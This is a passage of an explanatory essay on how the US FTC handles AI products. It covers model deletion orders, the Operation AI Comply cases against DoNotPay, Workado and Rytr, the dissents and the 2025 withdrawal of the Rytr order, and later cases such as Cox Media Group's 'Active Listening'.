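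The settlements don't answer the question either, because a judge who approves an agreed order doesn't have to decide whether the FTC could have won the same terms at trial. It is unclear whether the FTC has obtained another model deletion order since January 2025, or whether a court has refused one. The remedy has had support from both parties. The Everalbum vote was unanimous under a Republican chairman, and the vote to refer the WW/Kurbo case to the Justice Department was 5–0 under a Democratic one.

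A company that fought deletion would probably argue that destroying a valuable model punishes past conduct, rather than preventing future violations as an order to stop a practice does. It could point to *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that the agency's power to seek injunctions in federal court does not let it recover money. The FTC could answer that deleting a model involves no payment, and that a company continues to benefit from the violation as long as it uses the model. That answer seems strong when the company trained the model directly on data it got by deception, as with Cambridge Analytica.

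That argument would have been harder to make against Everalbum. The FTC brought one count about users' control over face recognition and another about undeleted photos, but it did not charge that the training itself was illegal. Everalbum had also left deactivated accounts out of its training sets, so the violation over undeleted photos had little to do with the models.

### Too harsh or too mild?

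The cost of deletion depends on how expensive the model was to train, which may have little to do with how much harm the company did. In the example of the billion images, the company would lose a whole model over data that contributed almost nothing to it. The usual reply is that companies should check their data before training on it, and the Washington Legal Foundation took the Everalbum order to mean that compliance has to start "at inception". That is reasonable for a company that deceived its users, but less so for one that made an honest mistake with a tiny part of its data. In such cases the FTC can write a narrower order, like the one it wrote for Ring.

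Others doubt that deletion is harsh enough. According to a LexBlog post, even deletion orders combined with big fines may have limited success against companies whose business depends on collecting as much data as possible. The FTC can't impose fines for many first violations of Section 5, and in a letter about the Everalbum case it urged Congress to change this. Without the clause requiring it to delete its models, Everalbum would have lost some photos and embeddings but kept the technology it was selling.

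Despite the deletion clause, Paravision was still selling face recognition a year after the order and described its technology as among the highest ranked in the world. Deletion is probably a more serious threat to a developer that would have to repeat a very expensive training run.

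## How does the FTC test claims about AI products, and why was the Rytr order withdrawn?

The FTC compares what a company promised about its AI product with the evidence the company had for the promise. It often doesn't need to measure the product, because a company that never tested its claim has no evidence to show. The case against Rytr was different because the FTC accused the company only of supplying an AI writing tool that customers could use to write fake reviews, not of making false claims. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr because it no longer thought the company had broken the law.

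### Five cases in one announcement

On September 25, 2024, the FTC announced five cases together as Operation AI Comply. Lina Khan, then its chair, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books" (FTC, 2024).

Three of the cases were against businesses that sold online stores, or training in how to run them, as a way to get rich with AI. Ascend Ecom charged customers tens of thousands of dollars for stores on sites such as Amazon and promised five-figure monthly incomes by the second year. The FTC put customers' losses at $25 million or more. Ecommerce Empire Builders sold training for almost $2,000 and ready-made stores for up to $35,000, and advertised incomes of $10,000 a month. FBA Machine, which the FTC had already sued in June, allegedly cost its customers over $15.9 million. Federal courts temporarily halted all three businesses and placed them under the control of receivers.

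AI played little part in these cases. The main allegation was that customers didn't earn what the sellers had promised, which staff can check from sales records without examining any software. The FTC business blog post *Operation AI Comply* (Ensor, 2024) called these cases "oldies but not-so-goodies". The other two cases, against DoNotPay and Rytr, depended much more on what the software did.

### How "robot lawyer" became a testable claim

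DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", at one point charging $36 every two months. It promised "ironclad" demand letters, help suing people in small claims court, and contracts tailored to the customer. Its website also attributed a quotation praising it to the Los Angeles Times, but the FTC traced the quotation to a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where young people post their own writing.

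"Robot lawyer" is too vague to test. In its complaint, the FTC split the phrase into narrower claims. It alleged, for example, that the ads stated or implied that the service applied the relevant law to each customer's situation and used legal expertise to avoid complications such as statutes of limitations (the deadlines for suing).

An investigator can check claims like these. DoNotPay's chatbot asked an assault victim only for a "short phrase" describing the incident, so it never collected the facts it needed to apply the law. If the customer typed anything more, the chatbot replied with an irrelevant message about account settings. It then produced a half-page letter. The FTC described this exchange in so much detail that someone had probably run the service or read its code, but it did not say who.

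According to the FTC, DoNotPay had also never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not tested the accuracy of most of the documents and advice, and it had no lawyers, on staff or outside, to do so. None of its technology, which included a connection to ChatGPT, had been trained on a comprehensive and current collection of US law.

That was enough to support the main charge, that the claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. The FTC did not have to show how much worse DoNotPay's letters were than a lawyer's, and it published no such comparison. A fair test might have been to give the same 200 disputes to the service and to practicing lawyers, then have other lawyers grade the letters without knowing who wrote them. DoNotPay should have done a test like this before it ran the ads.

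The FTC also charged DoNotPay with making false or misleading claims. The company had advertised a tool that it said could find hundreds of legal violations on a small business's website using only the customer's email address.

The order became final in January 2025. DoNotPay, which neither admitted nor denied the allegations, had to pay $193,000 and email people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. For 20 years it may not claim that a product performs like a lawyer, or like any other professional, without "competent and reliable evidence". The FTC defined this as tests, studies or similar evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods their profession accepts. DoNotPay must also keep any test results that contradict its claims.

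The order does not require DoNotPay to test anything if it makes no claims. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked for audits before release and throughout the product's life, but the FTC (2025) replied that the evidence rule was sufficient. That rule makes sense as a remedy for false advertising, but it does less for a customer who gets a bad letter from a service that makes modest claims.

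### Other people's tests

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company had not built, trained or fine-tuned the underlying model, which was publicly available on the website Hugging Face. The model's developers had trained it to classify academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing content. On non-academic text, the model correctly identified AI-written passages only 53.2% of the time, according to CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities*.

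CyberScoop's quotation from the complaint shows that the 53.2% came from testing data produced by the model's own developers. The FTC's press release called this "independent testing", which is true only in that Workado didn't do it. The FTC doesn't seem to have run its own test. The useful technical step was probably identifying which model Workado used and finding out what its developers already knew.

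The head of the Bureau of Consumer Protection said the product "did no better than a coin toss", but the 53.2% figure doesn't establish that. As the complaint is worded, 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. Suppose it catches 53 of 100 AI-written texts and wrongly flags 2 of 100 human ones. It is then right about 151 of 200 texts, or about 76%, which is much better than a coin toss. If it instead wrongly flags 53 of the human texts, it is right about only 100 of the 200, no better than a coin toss. Telling these cases apart requires the false positive rate, which was also missing from the figures in the Rite Aid case. Workado's claim of 98% accuracy is still wrong for AI-written marketing text, because the detector misses nearly half of it.

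The order requires no payment from Workado. The company must have sound and timely evidence whenever it makes a claim about a detector's effectiveness, and must post a description of that evidence on its website within a day, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). The posting rule is better than anything in the DoNotPay order because customers and rival engineers can check the evidence for weaknesses.

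The FTC also brought cases against IntelliVision and Evolv in late 2024. Neither was among the five original cases, and the FTC's lists are inconsistent about whether they belong to the sweep. IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. The evidence against that claim came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body that tests many companies' face recognition software, which found that IntelliVision's error rates differed between groups. Evolv claimed that its AI scanners detected weapons while ignoring harmless objects. Some of the evidence against it came from schools that used the scanners, including one where a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student.

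Ensor warned companies that in an investigation "our technologists and others" could examine a product and work out what it really did, but she did not name the Office of Technology. According to the DoNotPay order, the Bureau of Consumer Protection prepared the draft complaint. The contacts in the Workado notice are two bureau attorneys in its Northwest office.

### From "dog shampoo" to a detailed review

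Rytr's writing assistant could generate 43 kinds of text, including emails, blog posts and, from April 2021, "Testimonial & Review". A user chose a language, a tone and a level of creativity, typed a few keywords, and got up to three versions of a review. A $29 monthly subscription allowed unlimited output.

In one session that the FTC described, the user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". In the resulting review, a delighted dog owner reported that their pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. The user had supplied none of those details. A language model generates what a dog shampoo review usually contains, and here it had no information about an actual dog.

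The usage figures came from Rytr's own records. At least 630 subscribers had generated more than 100 reviews each, and 24 had generated more than 10,000. One subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews for packing and moving services. Another generated over 39,200 in December 2022 for "replica" designer handbags and watches, an average of about one every 68 seconds. The FTC did not explain whether it counted each version of a review separately, so the number of reviews that users asked for could be as little as a third of these totals, though even a third of the largest totals is far more than anyone could write honestly.

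The FTC argued that offering Rytr's tool was unfair because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews that consumers couldn't spot, and because the tool had little or no legitimate use. It also argued that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. This doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing maker that sold falsely labeled woolens to shops. The maker was liable even though the shops knew the labels were false, because it had equipped them to fool their customers.

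The FTC usually pairs a "means" charge with a charge that someone actually deceived consumers, according to Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, but it did not do so in the Rytr case. To challenge DoNotPay's claims, the FTC needed only the company's ads and whatever evidence the company had to support them. But the harm in Rytr depended on what customers did with the text after they copied it, and the FTC did not identify any review that anyone had posted.

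### The dissents and the majority's answer

The Commission approved the proposed settlement by 3–2. The two dissenters, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, divided the charges between them.

In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) argued that courts had mostly applied the doctrine behind the "means" charge to suppliers of false marketing material and to products that were deceptive in themselves or had no lawful use, such as boards made for illegal lotteries. He argued that the maker of a product with both honest and dishonest uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to break the law. Otherwise, he wrote, the FTC could go after the makers of pencils and word processors. He also thought the case threatened free speech. But he conceded that he might have supported it if the tool had no legitimate use.

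In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) disputed the FTC's unfairness claim. She objected that the FTC had assumed customers posted the drafts unedited and had ignored the value of a drafting aid. Using the dog shampoo example, she argued that a real owner who reads the line about shedding might remember that the dog has been shedding more and write a more useful review.

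That is plausible for one customer with a dog, but it doesn't explain 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month, which Holyoak admitted seemed "likely to have been fake if used".

The FTC majority relied heavily on numbers like these in its December response to public comments (FTC, 2024). One critic, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, had called the harms speculative in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024). The FTC replied that the case was limited to its facts: the tool needed almost no input, had no limit on output, and had customers who generated thousands of reviews for particular companies. It denied that offering a review generator was illegal in itself. Consumer Reports (2024) supported the settlement, arguing that such a service would likely produce misleading reviews and that the injury was foreseeable.

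The majority could have pleaded a stronger case. Since the figures were in Rytr's own records, the FTC could have alleged that the company had reason to know what its heaviest users were doing, which would have partly met Ferguson's test. The FTC also had the text of at least some of the reviews. An in-house engineer could have searched review sites for the same sentences, and even one match would have answered the dissenters' most effective point. It is unclear whether anyone ran such a search.

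The order became final on December 16, 2024. It banned Rytr for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews, according to the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). The order didn't clearly stop a customer from using one of Rytr's general writing tools to write a review.

### Why the FTC withdrew the order

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22 the FTC set aside the Rytr order, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action*. The vote was 2–0. Ferguson, now chairman, and Mark Meador were the only commissioners, and the three who had approved the order had left.

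The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* closely follows the two dissents. On the "means" charge, the Commission found that Rytr supplied no deceptive marketing material, that its tool was not inherently deceptive, and that the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known of illegal use. On unfairness, it found that the complaint showed no likely injury and failed to weigh the benefits. The Commission reasoned that an order that corrects no violation helps nobody, so any burden it puts on innovation is undue.

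The Action Plan therefore explains why the FTC reopened the case, but its decision to withdraw the order rests almost entirely on the legal argument. The Commission gave no evidence that the ban had harmed Rytr or anyone else. Rytr had already stopped offering the review feature by September 2024, before the FTC announced the settlement.

Part of the Commission's legal argument for withdrawing the order is also weak. The Commission wrote that the FTC had acknowledged honest uses of the tool in its complaint, including "creating an editable first draft of a review". But in the paragraph cited, the FTC only accused the service of generating "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort", and elsewhere in the complaint it alleged that the tool had little or no legitimate use.

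Consumer groups had answered the dissents before the order was final. Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum* called the dissenters' points worthy of consideration but did not accept them as reasons to drop the case. A practical objection to the withdrawal is that, although people who post fake reviews can still face action under the FTC's rule on reviews, finding thousands of anonymous posters is much harder than stopping one supplier.

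As the FTC pleaded the case, the dissenters were probably right about the "means" charge. Unfairness was a closer question because the statute covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury. No judge ruled on either point, and Rytr agreed to both the settlement in 2024 and its withdrawal in 2025, so no party argued against either. Another company with a similar tool faces little risk from the present Commission, but a future Commission could bring the same kind of case with better evidence.

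### What the FTC still pursues

The withdrawal did not affect cases about false claims. Ferguson had voted for the DoNotPay settlement in 2024, and the Commission cited that settlement in the Rytr withdrawal as an example of the work it would continue. The Commission had also brought the Workado case in April 2025, after the change in leadership.

The clearest later example involves Cox Media Group and two small marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, which sold local businesses a service called "Active Listening". The three companies claimed that AI could pick out useful conversations through people's phones, televisions and smart speakers, then aim ads at those people, who they said had agreed to it. The service used no voice data. Customers got email lists that the companies had bought from data brokers and resold at a markup, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20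 years of FTC oversight over fake AI* (2026).

The FTC announced final orders totaling $930,000 on August 27, 2026, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes orders with Cox, two other firms over AI-powered marketing* (2026). Cox's share was $880,000, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026). Tracing where the lists came from would show that the advertised system didn't exist, so nobody needed to measure a model's accuracy. The FTC added that if the service had worked as advertised, collecting people's conversations without adequate consent would also have been illegal, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Finalizes $930,000 Settlement Over ‘Active Listening’ Claims*.

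The FTC has also moved beyond individual advertising cases. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, and in October it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents. If either inquiry led to a case, the FTC would find it easier to challenge a false promise about safety than harm the system caused, because a case about harm would require proof of the kind of injury that the FTC found missing in Rytr.
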